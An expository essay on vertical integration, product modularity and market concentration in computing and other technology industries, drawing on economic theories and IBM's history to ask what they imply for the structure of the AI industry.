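# Integration and Disaggregation in Technology Industries as Evidence about the Structure of AI

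## What integration, modularity and concentration mean

Technology companies have organised production in two ways. Sometimes a single firm has designed the chips, built the machines and written the software that runs on them. At other times separate firms have each done one of those jobs and sold the result to the next firm. Computing, semiconductors, cars and telecommunications have all moved between integrated and specialised production. Some people read these movements as a cycle and ask whether it helps predict if AI capability will end up in a few monolithic systems or spread over many specialised ones.

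Industries have shifted between vertical integration and disaggregation. Baldwin (2017), in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, looks for the technological forces that gave rise to vertically integrated corporations in the late nineteenth century, and for the opposing forces that turned the computer industry from vertical to horizontal a hundred years later. Applying this history to AI is doubtful because "integrated" can describe three different things: the boundary of the firm (who owns which stages of production), the architecture of the product (how its parts depend on one another), and the concentration of the market (how few firms hold most of it). History about one of them is not automatically evidence about the others.

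### Firm, product and market

Vertical integration means that one firm owns successive stages of production, such as chip design, chip manufacture and computer assembly. Disaggregation, which economists also call vertical disintegration, means that those stages pass to separate, specialised firms. Both definitions cover only ownership. Robertson and Langlois (1994), in *Innovation, Networks, and Vertical Integration*, distinguish ownership from coordination, which is how far two stages exchange information and plan their work together. A car maker can own a parts company and still buy from it on much the same terms as from any outsider, while two firms with no owner in common can run a joint development project, deal only with each other and share technical information freely.

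*The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm* (Ulrich, 1995) provides the standard vocabulary for products. It defines architecture as the scheme that allocates a product's functions to its physical parts. Its example is a trailer, which has to hitch to a vehicle, protect the cargo from the weather, reduce air drag, carry the load, suspend the structure and transfer the load to the road. In one design, each function has its own part. For example, a box protects the cargo, a bed carries the load and springs suspend the structure. In another, an upper and a lower half-shell enclose the cargo, and slots in the shells leave strips of material that act as leaf springs, so the same parts both protect the cargo and provide the suspension.

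The trailer with one part per job has a modular architecture if its parts also meet at suitable interfaces. An interface is a specification that lets two parts, or two firms, work together without joint design. Between the trailer's box and its bed, the interface specifies the dimensions of the contact surfaces, the positions and sizes of the bolt holes, and the greatest force the joint should bear. Ulrich calls two parts coupled if a change to one forces a change to the other for the product to work. For example, if the box has a slot that fits the exact thickness of the bed, then a heavier cargo that needs a thicker bed also needs a new box. A modular architecture has fixed interfaces without this coupling, so an engineer can change each part alone. In an integral architecture, the parts depend on one another, so engineers must design them together.

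Modular and integral designs are the ends of a scale. Ulrich concedes that almost any two connected parts are coupled to some extent, since making one 1,000°C hotter would mean changing its neighbour. He therefore counts parts as coupled only if a useful change to one requires a change to the other. MacDuffie's (2013) study of the car industry, *Modularity-as-Property, Modularization-as-Process, and ‘Modularity’-as-Frame*, adds that most products mix modular and integral traits. It also finds that the classification depends on the level of analysis, because a component that connects simply to the rest of the product may have tightly coupled parts inside.

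Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of one market or one layer, a layer being one stage of an industry treated as its own market. The usual measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Twenty equal firms score 20 × 5² = 500, two equal firms score 2 × 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. When a firm buys its own supplier, the index doesn't change in either market, because neither has lost a competitor. According to *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025), the 2023 American guidelines replaced separate sets for horizontal mergers, which join competitors, and vertical mergers, which join a firm to its supplier or customer. The horizontal set dated from 2010 and the vertical set from 2020. The new guidelines also lowered a concentration threshold to its pre-2010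 level, so the level of concentration that officially counts as worrying changes with policy.

### One music player, three changes

An imaginary music player consists of a chip, software and a case. Twenty firms sell such players and have equal shares of the market. Each firm makes all three parts itself, and the parts connect through fixed interfaces, so a new case fits the old chip.

In the first case, all twenty firms spin off their chip and software divisions as independent companies and buy from them what they used to make themselves. Vertical integration has given way to disaggregation, but the players they sell are identical to last year's, and twenty firms still compete at every stage.

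This time, only the product differs from the starting example. The engineers redesign the case to carry away the heat of one particular chip, and the programmers write the software around that chip's timing. Nobody can alter the chip without reworking the rest, so the architecture has become integral. Each firm still owns all its stages and still faces nineteen rivals.

If eighteen of the original twenty firms fail instead, and the two survivors split the market equally, concentration rises from 500 to 5,000. Integration and modularity stay the same, since each survivor still makes everything in-house and the player's design hasn't changed.

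An industry can also disaggregate while one of its layers becomes more concentrated. Suppose the twenty firms spin off their chip divisions, and one of the new chip makers then drives out the other nineteen. The industry is now disaggregated, but its chip layer is a monopoly. An observer who noticed only the disaggregation would wrongly expect market power to have spread.

Real music players can also be modular in one respect and integrated in another. Sony's Walkman was a modular product developed within one firm. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) describes how a close-knit team designed it as a reconfigurable platform, which gave Sony high variety at low cost. Apple's iPod is harder to classify. MacDuffie notes that one can treat it as a model of modular architecture, or credit its success to the integration of the hardware with the iTunes software and a new way of selling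 music, and that both readings could be true.

The structure of a firm and the structure of its product tend to match, which is one reason people confuse them. The mirroring hypothesis, the subject of Colfer and Baldwin's review, predicts that organisational ties such as shared employment, a shared site or regular communication will match the technical dependencies in the work. Of the 142 studies reviewed, 50 looked for this match in firms or industries without judging performance. Among those, 35 found it, 11 found it in part and 4 did not. But of the 18 studies of open collaborative projects, most of them in software, 10 found no match.

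The sample is far from random, since 39 of the studies are about software and few cover service industries. Even taken at face value, the 70 per cent figure supports a decent rule of thumb but not a deduction. Someone who knows only that a product is modular should guess that separate firms make its parts, but should expect to be wrong, or partly wrong, fairly often. The hypothesis does not predict how many firms compete at each stage.

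### Transaction costs, kinds of innovation and bottlenecks

Explanations of why industries change structure rely partly on transaction costs, which are the costs of finding, contracting with and policing an outside supplier. Baldwin (2007), in *Where do transactions come from?*, defines a transaction as a transfer that both sides agree on and one side pays for. Somebody has to specify what is transferred, count it and arrange payment. This is easy for 10,000 finished chips but close to impossible for the half-formed suggestions that a chip designer and a programmer exchange during a project, because nobody could say beforehand what counts as one suggestion or what it is worth.

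An autonomous innovation needs a change in only one stage of production, while a systemic innovation requires coordinated changes in several. A chip that uses less power and fits the old socket is autonomous. A new method of compressing music is systemic if the chip needs new circuits to decode it and programmers must rewrite the player's software. Robertson and Langlois point out that specialised firms can miss systemic innovations, because news of a discovery at one stage may never reach the stage that could use it. This is one of several reasons economists give for integration.

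A bottleneck is the stage whose capacity or quality limits the whole system. If the chip plant makes 1,000 chips a week, the firm can ship at most 1,000 players a week, however many cases it can mould. When a single firm controls the bottleneck, competition at the other stages does little to weaken that firm.

### The layers of AI

The AI industry has four main layers, from bottom to top: chips, data centres, models and applications. The most important chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Often a fabless firm, which has no factory, designs the chips, and a foundry, which makes chips designed by others, manufactures them. Data centres house thousands of chips and supply them with power and cooling. Their owners use the machines themselves or rent them out as cloud computing. Developers use these machines to train models, which are programs whose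 behaviour comes from adjusting billions of numerical settings to fit data. Applications use models for tasks such as answering customers or writing code, and many access a model over the internet through a published interface. A firm may operate in one of these layers or in all four.

Who owns the layers doesn't determine how engineers build the AI system itself. In a monolithic AI system, one trained model or one unified agent (a program that pursues a goal over many steps) does most tasks. In Ulrich's terms, many functions map onto one component. The alternative is to combine separately built components, such as one model that reads documents, another that plans, and ordinary software that passes work between them. In the notes to an episode of the podcast The Innovation Show, Carliss Baldwin, the Harvard Business School scholar behind several of the works above, applies the older vocabulary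 to AI agents, treating them as modules that a company can orchestrate only after mapping the tasks and transfers in its own workflows.

The phrase "a few monolithic systems" in the opening question combines a claim about architecture ("monolithic") with a claim about concentration ("few"), but it includes no claim about who owns the chips or the data centres. A company that owned everything from the chip to the application could run a thousand specialised models, and fifty companies that rent all their computers could each sell a monolithic system. So the fact that computer makers once integrated vertically, or later stopped, is evidence about AI capability only if a further argument connects ownership to the design of the system or to the number of competitors.

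### What a cycle would have to be

To support a forecast, a cycle would have to be a repeated sequence, with a known cause, in cases comparable to the new one.

The simplest requirement for a cycle is that it repeats. An industry that was integrated and then disaggregated has changed only once, which is equally consistent with a cycle, a one-way trend or an accident. To show a cycle, it would have to integrate and disaggregate again, and a forecast with a date would also require roughly regular intervals between changes. In all seven of the descriptive industry studies that Colfer and Baldwin reviewed, the industry disaggregated after designs became more modular. In two other studies, of bicycle drive trains and British construction, the industry consolidated. Industries can therefore move in either direction, but single changes in different industries don't show that any one of them is due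 to reverse.

Even if the sequence does repeat, a forecaster who doesn't know the cause cannot tell whether it will continue or what to look for in AI. If industries disaggregate once engineers have settled on stable interfaces, the forecaster should look for stable interfaces, but these may not matter if industries disaggregate because a court orders it. Correct explanations of each change also don't establish a cycle, since one set of forces may explain why firms integrated and another why they split up a century later. A cycle requires either that integration and specialisation each create the conditions for their own undoing, or that some outside force keeps recurring.

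Forecasters have already gone wrong by treating unlike cases as comparable. Robertson and Langlois criticize rival schools that drew on history to recommend either giant firms or networks of small ones. They call projecting past trends forward "a fundamentally ahistorical procedure" because each experience belongs to its own context. Taken strictly, this would rule out learning anything from other industries, but they propose the milder approach of working out how firms behave under given conditions, such as the scope of an innovation and the maturity of the industry. On that view, a past case is comparable to AI if it shares the conditions that caused the outcome, not simply because both involve technology.

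The personal computer has been the favourite comparison, but MacDuffie suspects that it is the exception. Its functions map precisely onto its components, its interfaces are open standards across the industry, and the boundaries between its modules coincide with the boundaries between firms. In 1999 the management scholar Charles Fine predicted that Chrysler would be "the Compaq of the auto industry", after the PC maker that had helped push computing towards a horizontal structure. Chrysler was handing design work to large suppliers, and Fine expected the rest of the industry to follow. But each car maker shared its interfaces only with its own suppliers, and the parts of a car turned out to depend on one another in ways that the car makers had not mapped.

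## Why industries integrate and why they come apart

Economists have proposed several conditions that could determine whether an industry integrates or splits into specialized firms. The main ones are market size, the cost of dealing with outside firms, the kind of innovation under way, the gap between what a product can do and what buyers want, and production technology. Several of these can affect an industry at once and push in opposite directions, so a theory that describes one mechanism correctly can still predict the wrong outcome for a particular industry.

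### The size of the market

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that the division of labour depends on the extent of the market. In a remote Highland settlement, each household bakes its own bread because there are too few customers to keep a baker busy. *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (Stigler, 1951) applied this idea to firms. It treated a firm as a series of operations, such as storing materials, shaping them, selling the product and giving customers credit, each with its own costs. As volume grows, some operations become cheaper per unit and others become more expensive. A firm can't simply expand to lower the cost of the first kind, because the second kind would raise its total costs. It would do better to leave the first kind to a specialist that serves the whole industry, but a small industry can't keep a specialist in business.

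Suppose that makers of music players must test the one chip in each player. Testing by hand costs $20 a chip. A machine costs $1 million a year to own and almost nothing more per chip. When the whole industry sells 10,000 players a year, even a machine shared by every maker would cost $100 a chip, so they all test by hand. When the industry sells 200,000, a specialist that tests everyone's chips spends only $5 on each. A maker with a tenth of that market would still spend $50 a chip on its own machine, so the makers stop testing and buy the service. Stigler points out that the first specialist has a monopoly, but a weak one, because it cannot charge more than the makers would spend on testing the chips themselves (here, $20). As the industry grows further, rival specialists enter.

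Stigler predicted that industries disaggregate as they grow and integrate as they decline. Firms in a young industry design their own equipment and train their own workers because nobody else can do it yet. Specialists take over this work as the industry grows. When it shrinks, the specialists fail and the surviving firms have to take the work back.

The evidence in the article is thin, as Stigler admits. In 1919, 602 of 4,635 American manufacturing companies with more than one plant, or 13.0 per cent, had plants that supplied one another. In 1937 the figure was 565 of 5,625, or 10.0 per cent. The share fell, as the theory predicts, but companies with several plants probably grew in importance over the period, so integrated firms may have made a larger share of all goods even as they became a smaller share of multi-plant companies. Stigler's longest example is textile machinery. Cotton mills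 at first built machines in their own workshops, and the machinery business then separated from the mills and gave up sidelines such as locomotives and machine tools. When the cotton market declined in the 1920s, the machinery firms began making paper machinery, oil burners and refrigerators. The specialization during growth fits the theory well, but the diversification during decline fits less well, because a firm that adds refrigerators widens its range of products without taking back any earlier or later stage of making textile machines.

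Later economists modeled the argument formally and found that it depends on certain conditions. Elberfeld (2002), in *Market size and vertical integration*, confirms Stigler's hypothesis for markets where firms compete and newcomers can enter freely. De Fontenay and Hogendorn (2005), in *Entry and Vertical Disintegration*, show that coordination failures can block an efficient separation, and that established firms may be able to exploit these failures. This could happen in the chip-testing example if the specialist won't buy the machine until the makers promise to use it, and no maker will close its test bench until the specialist is in business.

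Stigler also describes firms integrating to get around a price set by a government or a cartel, a motive unrelated to market size. During and just after the Second World War, American price controls kept some materials below what buyers would have paid. A buyer could not legally offer more for an extra ton, but could buy the supplier, and a wave of vertical mergers followed. Private monopolies had the same effect. After German coal producers formed a cartel in 1893 and prices stiffened, steel companies that had bought their fuel on the market acquired their own mines. In both cases, the incentive to integrate would have disappeared if the price had been free to move.

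### Transaction costs and hold-up

Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist, given that people could in principle buy every task on the market. He answered that firms save on transaction costs, but that organising work inside a firm also has costs, which rise as the firm grows. A firm therefore takes on one more transaction as long as organising it inside costs less than buying from another firm. Stratechery's *AI Integration and Modularization* takes this rule as the starting point for the modern debate. The rule is hard to dispute, but it predicts little until somebody specifies which transactions are expensive.

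Oliver Williamson argued from the 1970s onwards that market transactions are expensive when they involve specialised assets. Suppose a supplier spends $10 million on moulds that fit only one buyer's music player and would fetch $1 million as scrap. The buyer has promised payments worth $12 million above the supplier's running costs. Once the moulds exist, the buyer can offer $2 million instead, and the supplier will still do better to accept than to scrap them. Economists call this hold-up. A supplier that foresees it will refuse to make the moulds or will charge for the risk. A complete contract would solve the problem, but nobody can write down every future change in design, volume and cost. If the buyer owns the supplier, neither gains by forcing worse terms on the other. Williamson's theory therefore predicts that firms will integrate when assets are specialised to one trading partner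 and buy on the market when the assets could serve many customers.

*Make or Buy Decisions and Investments in New Process Technology* (2020) supports the prediction but finds that transaction costs led to integration indirectly. Buyers were more likely to invest in a new production process of their own when a supplier's assets were specialised, and the new process then let them make the part for less than the supplier's price. An observer who saw only the final step would conclude that the buyer integrated because it could produce the part for less, and would miss that transaction costs had encouraged the investment that made this possible.

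Baldwin extends hold-up from specialised machines to bottlenecks. Her model has an upstream firm that makes a product and a downstream firm that sells it. If both can expand freely, prices and orders coordinate them well enough. The seller advertises and orders more, the maker invests in cost-cutting machinery, the price falls, and the seller has reason to advertise again. But if the maker's plant is at its limit, the advertising is wasted. The seller could pay to expand the plant, but the maker controls the stage that limits sales, so it can demand a large share of the gain.

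The same problem discourages each firm from improving its own stage. Suppose each firm must spend $10 million to clear its bottleneck, and each earns an extra $100 million in revenue only if both do so. If both invest, each gains $90 million. A firm that invests alone loses its $10 million, so neither benefits from going first and the bottlenecks may remain. A single owner would pay for both improvements. Baldwin uses this to explain why integrated corporations came to dominate American industry around 1900, after decades of enormous growth in output. Between 1866 and 1879, the capacity of the largest oil refineries rose from 500 to 6,500 barrels a day, and a bottleneck anywhere between the well and the customer could waste much of that investment. But two firms could also agree to invest together, so the model explains integration only where such agreements are hard to reach or enforce.

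Stigler disputed the belief that dealings between firms are expensive and dealings within them are free, and cited Victorian England as evidence against it. In 1861 about 5,800 people made small arms in Birmingham, most of them in a small district around one church. The typical master gun-maker owned only a warehouse. He bought barrels, locks, sights and triggers from independent makers, then passed the parts to a long series of craftsmen who each did one job, such as fitting the barrel to the stock. Boys and carts could carry parts between neighbouring workshops at little cost. But Stigler conceded in a footnote that American production methods later revolutionised the trade, and that the Birmingham system seems to have been bad at technical experiment.

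### Innovation across stages, and products that are not good enough

Birmingham's difficulty fits a theory that the economist David Teece developed in the 1980s about systemic innovation, which requires several stages of production to change together. Polaroid's instant photography, for example, needed a new kind of film and a new camera at the same time. If the stages belong to different firms, each owner has to understand the plan, agree to it and spend money that will pay off only if the others do the same. Any of them can delay to bargain for a bigger share, and the inventor may have to reveal the idea just to get the others interested. An integrated firm can share the information internally and instruct its divisions to change together. Specialists have the advantage when an innovation is autonomous, meaning that it doesn't require changes elsewhere. An outside supplier can develop a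 better turbocharger without redesigning the car, so many suppliers can try at once and those who succeed can profit. Teece's theory predicts that an industry's structure will depend on which kind of innovation matters most at the time, so an industry could switch between integration and disaggregation more than once.

The disk drive industry alternated between integration and disaggregation, according to a history by the Harvard management scholar Clayton Christensen that Fine and Whitney (1996) summarise in *Is the Make-Buy Decision Process a Core Competence?* Vertically integrated firms with integral designs typically made the breakthroughs that opened a new generation of drives. Within each generation, engineers then settled what each component should do, suppliers multiplied and outsourcing became easy. The next generation began with integration again. New generations of technology drove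 these reversals, so an industry without new generations would have no reason to follow the pattern.

In Christensen's own theory, set out in *The Innovator's Solution*, the same movement depends on customers. In his account, as Stratechery quotes it, firms compete on performance while products are not yet good enough for their customers. Standard interfaces hold these firms back because engineers cannot adjust both sides of a fixed interface to get the most out of the available technology. The best products therefore have integral architectures, and a firm that builds one must control the design and manufacture of every critical part. Christensen argues that nobody could have run an independent business making mainframe computers to order in their early years, because the design and the manufacturing method depended on each other.

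Eventually products perform better than most customers can use. Customers stop paying extra for performance and care more about price, convenience and choice. Firms can then give up some performance in return for fixed interfaces, and specialists that improve one part at a time overtake the integrated producers. So integration should win while products fall short, then give way to modularity once they are more than good enough.

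Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, accepts the first half of this and rejects the second, at least for consumer products. Christensen regularly predicted that Apple would lose its lead in smartphones to modular competitors, but it did not. Thompson argues that the theory includes only costs an accountant could measure, and omits that dividing a product among several firms makes it less pleasant to use. Companies that buy for their staff tend to ignore this, but some consumers will pay much more to avoid it. For those consumers, a phone may never be good enough in Christensen's sense. The theory depends heavily on this threshold, which is hard to observe. If "good enough" means only that modular products have started to win, the prediction cannot fail. To test it, someone would have to measure, before the industry changes, whether customers still pay for better performance. Thompson also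 applies his argument to AI companies, where the same difficulty arises.

### Firms that create their own suppliers

Michael Jacobides and Sidney Winter argued in 2005 that firms often deliberately change the cost of using the market, which all the theories above treat as something firms have to accept. Their argument starts from differences in what firms do well. Suppose that one lender is good at finding people who want mortgages but has little money, while another has plenty of money and no branches. Both would gain if the first could sell its loans to the second. At first this is too risky, because the buyer cannot tell a sound loan from a bad one. But the prospect of profit gives both a reason to agree on standard documents, common measures of a borrower's credit and rules about who bears which losses. Once these exist, other firms can use them too, and a new market opens between two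 stages of lending that one bank used to handle. American mortgage lending, which Jacobides studied in detail, separated in this way.

On this account, industries should disaggregate where firms have very different abilities at neighbouring stages and somebody stands to profit from making trade easier. If every firm is about equally good at everything, firms gain little from trade and the stages stay together, however cheap transactions become. Jacobides and Winter also describe how industries can reintegrate. After a separation, each specialist learns mostly about its own stage, and knowledge of how the stages fit together may decline. A firm that finds a better method spanning several stages can then beat the specialists by integrating.

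*How Design Rules Emerge and Evolve* (2023) argues that firms choosing a product's architecture weigh the expected gains from specialisation and trade against the transaction costs the architecture would create, both before and after they sign a contract. If that is right, ownership does not simply follow from architecture, because a firm may fix an interface because it wants outside suppliers, or leave the parts interdependent because it wants none. Forecasters waiting for stable interfaces should therefore also ask who would profit from them.

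### Fine's double helix

Charles Fine, who expected Chrysler to do for cars what Compaq had done for computers, also wrote the best-known theory of a full cycle. In it, an industry alternates between integrated firms with integral products and specialised firms with modular ones. Fine and Daniel Whitney, a colleague at MIT, set out the model in a 1996 paper. MIT Sloan's *Value Chain Strategy* lecture slides call it the "double helix".

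The sequence can start with a large firm that makes every important part of its product. It soon meets rivals that each concentrate on a single part and try to make it better. The large firm doesn't have to be the best at every part, but if it is bad at any, customers will leave for a package that is stronger where it matters to them. Keeping up in so many technical areas is hard, and it gets harder as the product becomes more complex. The firm also becomes rigid. The skills and routines that made it successful are hard to give up when the market changes, and its internal suppliers, which have a guaranteed customer, can grow complacent about cost and quality. Eventually the firm loses its position, or it gives in and buys parts from outside through fixed interfaces.

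Specialists now compete within each layer. Many parts become commodities with thin profits, but the layers rarely stay equal. A technical advance can make one part scarce and valuable, which gives its supplier market power over everyone who needs it. The supplier can require customers to buy neighbouring parts along with the scarce one. It can also engineer the parts together into a proprietary system that no longer accepts other firms' components. Firms in the commodity layers have a reason to integrate too, since a complete system may earn more than one interchangeable part. The industry then has a new integrated firm with an integral product, which begins to attract niche rivals. Fine and Whitney saw the start of this return to integration in the mid-1990s, when Intel moved from processors into circuit boards and Microsoft from operating systems into applications.

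Who gains power depends partly on who has the knowledge. After the Second World War, American electronics firms paid Japanese companies to mount components on circuit boards. The Japanese firms moved from assembly to designing components and then whole products, and between the 1950s and the 1970s they displaced their former customers in transistor radios, then black-and-white televisions, then colour televisions. Fine and Whitney therefore distinguish dependence for capacity, where the buyer could make the part but prefers not to, from dependence for knowledge, where the buyer no longer knows how. Buying an easily separated part for extra capacity carries little risk. The worst position is to rely on an outsider's knowledge for a part that interacts with everything else, because the buyer then cannot judge what it is getting or how to fit it in.

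The model is plausible but has serious gaps as a forecasting tool. Fine and Whitney call their views "somewhat speculative" and an attempt to organise anecdotes. Their diagram shows the forces as arrows but doesn't give their sizes or durations. Most of those forces also operate all the time. An integrated firm faces niche rivals while it benefits from bundling, so nearly any outcome fits the model unless someone can say in advance which pressure is stronger. The model also assumes that ownership and architecture change together, although the iPod and the Walkman suggest they can change separately. It does make one testable claim. The return to integration usually starts with concentration in a single layer, so an industry whose layers all stayed competitive should be slower to reintegrate. The MIT slides apply the double helix to telecommunications, cars, television and bicycles, but they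 label each period without testing the cycle.

Langlois (2003), in *The vanishing hand*, covers much the same history but sees no return to integration. The historian Alfred Chandler had described how giant integrated companies took over much of the American economy from the late nineteenth century, as managers replaced markets in coordinating production. Langlois treats those companies as a temporary episode in the longer division of labour that Smith described. In both accounts, integrated firms gave way to specialists in the late twentieth century, so that change cannot decide between them. Fine's theory implies that the specialists should recombine, while Langlois's implies that the trend towards specialisation should continue.

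### The weakest step and the best option

Baldwin derives industry structure from the way a technology creates value, and expresses the contrast in two formulas. The first covers step processes, such as making steel or sewing machines, in which every step is essential. If step i can handle qᵢ units a week, the capacity of the whole process is

Q = min(q₁, …, q_N),

which is the capacity of its slowest step. The value of the process is proportional to the expected value of Q.

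Suppose each step in a process can handle either 80 or 120 units in a given week, with equal chance and independently of the others. One step alone averages 100. A process with two steps reaches 120 only if both have a good week, which happens a quarter of the time, so its expected output is ¼ × 120 + ¾ × 80 = 90. With three steps, the chance that all have a good week falls to one in eight, and expected output falls to 85. With ten, it is barely above 80, even though each step still averages 100. More variation also lowers output. If the two steps could each handle 60 or 140 units, each would still average 100, but together they would average only 80.

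Managers of a step process therefore try to remove variation and find the slowest step. Baldwin argues that one firm with authority over all the steps can do this best. The alternative is to keep stocks of half-finished goods between steps, so that a bad week at one step does not immediately leave the next short of material. These buffers make the process more modular, but they tie up money and reduce efficiency. Nineteenth-century steelmakers instead saved a great deal by moving molten iron straight from the blast furnace to the converter, and later inventions joined the stages into one continuous flow.

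Her second formula is for platforms. A platform is a core to which users can add optional parts, as they add programs to a computer. Its value is proportional to

P × [E max(a₁, 0; k₁) + E max(a₂, 0; k₂) + …].

P is 1 if the user has the platform and 0 otherwise. For the first optional part, k₁ is the number of independent attempts to make a good version, and a₁ is the uncertain value of an attempt. The user takes the best version, or none if all are worse than nothing, so the formula includes a zero. E is the expected value. Since users can refuse a failure, another option never lowers the total, and greater variation can raise it.

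Baldwin illustrates the benefit of modularity with a computer made of four components: a drive system, a main board, a screen and packaging. Engineers redesign all four, and each redesign is equally likely to add $20 to the computer's value or subtract $20 from it. In the case she shows, the drive system and screen improve while the main board and packaging get worse. If the design is integral, the four changes have to be taken together, and their values cancel out. If it is modular, the engineers can keep the two improvements and the old versions of the other two components, which adds $40.

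The average over all outcomes is a fairer comparison than that single outcome. In the modular computer, each redesign is worth $20 half the time and nothing otherwise, because the engineers discard failures. That averages $10 a component, or $40 for all four. In the integral computer, they can only accept or reject all four redesigns together.

| Successful redesigns | Chance | Net change | Value kept if integral |
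|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | +$80 | $80 |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | +$40 | $40 |
| 2 | 6 in 16 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 4 in 16 | −$40 | $0 |
| 0 | 1 in 16 | −$80 | $0 |

The integral computer's expected gain is (1 × $80 + 4 × $40) ÷ 16 = $15. The modular computer gains $25 more, so modularity is worthwhile unless its interfaces cost more than that. This cost includes the work of specifying the interfaces and any performance engineers give up by respecting them, which is the loss Christensen had in mind. If each redesign could gain or lose $40 instead, all the results would double, and modularity would be worthwhile at interface costs of up to $50. More attempts widen the gap too. With two independent tries at every component, the modular computer gains $60 on average, while two tries at the complete integral package yield about $26. This is one reason opening a platform to many competing suppliers can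 be worthwhile, although the formula leaves out the cost of the extra attempts.

The modular computer's advantage depends on components succeeding or failing at least partly independently. If all four redesigns relied on the same new material, they might all work or all fail. The integral computer would then gain $80 half the time, for an average of $40, the same as the modular one, because there would never be a mix of good and bad new parts to choose from.

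Baldwin also warns against premature modularisation, which means fixing the interfaces before engineers understand how the parts affect one another. A new screen might pass all its own tests and still draw enough power to make the main board fail. Such hidden dependencies can delay a project or ruin the whole system. In the example, a one-in-four chance of a $100 failure would cancel the $25 advantage. This is a good reason to keep parts in one module while engineers don't yet understand how they interact, and the case for separating them improves as engineers learn.

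Baldwin argues that a company may struggle to keep a modular platform closed and make everything itself, because the interfaces that make it easy to sell upgrades also let competitors attach theirs just as easily. IBM had this problem in the 1970s. Platforms still rely on step processes, since each module has to be manufactured and the slowest step limits how fast that can happen.

Even a platform with thousands of outside suppliers can have a core that favours a single owner. In *Platform Advantages*, Nottingham (2024) explains how the second volume of Baldwin's *Design Rules* applies this idea to online marketplaces and social networks. Tightly coupled functions are easier to run inside one company, while loosely coupled ones create more value when spread over many. Between the two, there is room for an ecosystem of firms that coordinate by negotiation. On the large internet platforms,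 search, pricing and ad selection have to work together within milliseconds, which favours running the core inside one company. Nottingham notes that most of these processes exist to sell advertising in real time. A network that had no real-time advertising and could tolerate slightly stale search results could be much more loosely coupled, making it easier to divide the work among independent operators.

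## Computers: from IBM mainframes to the PC and back toward integration

The computer industry is the standard example of disaggregation. *Vertical Integration and Dis-integration of Computer Firms* (Malerba, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes how the first computer makers, including IBM, Burroughs and NCR, mainly bought vacuum tubes on the open market. After the transistor arrived in the 1950s, a few of the largest firms, including IBM, began to make their own components, while smaller computer makers kept buying them. Most accounts begin later, with IBM making nearly everything in its mainframes, the large central computers used by companies and governments.

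In the early 1960s IBM also adopted integrated circuits, which combine many transistors on one piece of silicon. These circuits contained parts of the computer's design, so chip engineers and system engineers had to work closely together. IBM also feared that outside suppliers would leak its plans, and that rapid growth would leave it short of components.

### A modular computer from an integrated firm

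Before System/360, IBM sold several families of computers that could not run one another's programs. Customers who outgrew one machine had to rewrite their software for the next, and IBM's own programmers had to repeat their work for each family. System/360, which IBM announced in 1964, replaced these families with a single range. Models of different sizes could run the same programs, and disk drives, printers and other equipment connected through standard interfaces. Baldwin calls it the first modular computer system. IBM was vertically integrated when it built this modular system, making its own circuits, processors, storage and software.

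IBM intended to supply all the modules itself. But by the early 1970s, other firms were selling "plug-compatible" storage and memory that customers could attach to an IBM machine without IBM's permission. Compatible processors followed. These products were always cheaper than IBM's and often faster. IBM had trouble keeping its interfaces secret because many employees knew them, and it could not patent them because most were ordinary conventions. It sued some of the newcomers for stealing trade secrets, and they countersued under antitrust law. The courts mostly upheld IBM's claims but awarded small damages, and many of the newcomers survived.

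Software opened up differently, through a change in pricing. Until 1969 IBM included programs, training and support in the price of its hardware, so a customer saved nothing by getting a program elsewhere. In June of that year, five months after the American government sued it for monopolising the industry, IBM announced separate prices for much of its software and services. Independent software firms could now compete against priced products instead of free ones. This "unbundling" made a software market possible where there had hardly been one, without changing any interface or breaking up any company.

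### The PC and its clones

In the 1970s the microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, made much smaller computers possible. Langlois and Robertson (1992), in *Networks and innovation*, trace the open design of these machines to the Altair of 1975. It had 256 bytes of memory, and switches and lights instead of a keyboard and screen, but it had slots for extra circuit boards. Its maker tried to keep the add-on business by tying popular software to its own inferior memory boards. Customers copied the software instead, and another firm was selling a clone of the computer within months. The Apple II of 1977 had eight slots because Apple's co-founder Stephen Wozniak insisted on them, although Steve Jobs thought they were unnecessary.

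IBM launched its Personal Computer on 12 August 1981 and assembled it almost entirely from parts bought on the market. Intel supplied the processor and Microsoft the operating system. Langlois and Robertson attribute the decision to buy parts to the need for speed. Curry and Kenney (1999), in *Beating the Clock*, add that IBM wanted to escape its own high costs and slow bureaucracy. Malerba and colleagues emphasise that capable chip suppliers already existed and that IBM lacked advanced skills in chips. According to Baldwin, two IBM managers, William Lowe and Don Estridge, had also learned from the plug-compatible firms that outside products could increase demand for a system as long as IBM controlled how it evolved.

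Hackaday's *The IBM PC That Broke IBM* (2017) reports that the PC sold fewer than 100,000 units in its first year but 750,000 by the end of 1983. IBM's revenue from the PC reached $4 billion by 1984, compared with $150 million for the whole personal computer market in 1979.

Intel and Microsoft would sell the PC's processor and operating system to any manufacturer. According to Hackaday's *Clone Wars* (2026), anyone who wanted to copy the PC also needed two other parts, the expansion bus, which connected add-on cards, and the BIOS, a program on a chip that started the machine and loaded the operating system. IBM published the details of the bus because it wanted other firms to make cards. It published the BIOS design to deter copying, since publication gave it a copyright, which it used to sue clone makers such as Corona and Eagle. The copyright covered the code but not what the code did,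 so competitors wrote new programs that behaved the same way. Soon clone makers could buy a compatible BIOS.

Clone makers had to match the IBM PC's actual behaviour as well as its published interfaces. Two popular programs, the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Flight Simulator, used undocumented features of IBM's hardware to run faster, and buyers used both programs to test whether a clone was fully compatible.

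The clones made the PC design more dominant but weakened IBM's own position. Most makers of incompatible machines closed, switched to the new standard or retreated to niches. *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026) describes the ecosystem as "closed by openness". IBM also lost the power to decide when PCs adopted new technology. When it hesitated over Intel's new 80386 processor, Compaq, the leading clone maker, released a computer with the chip in September 1986 and took market share.

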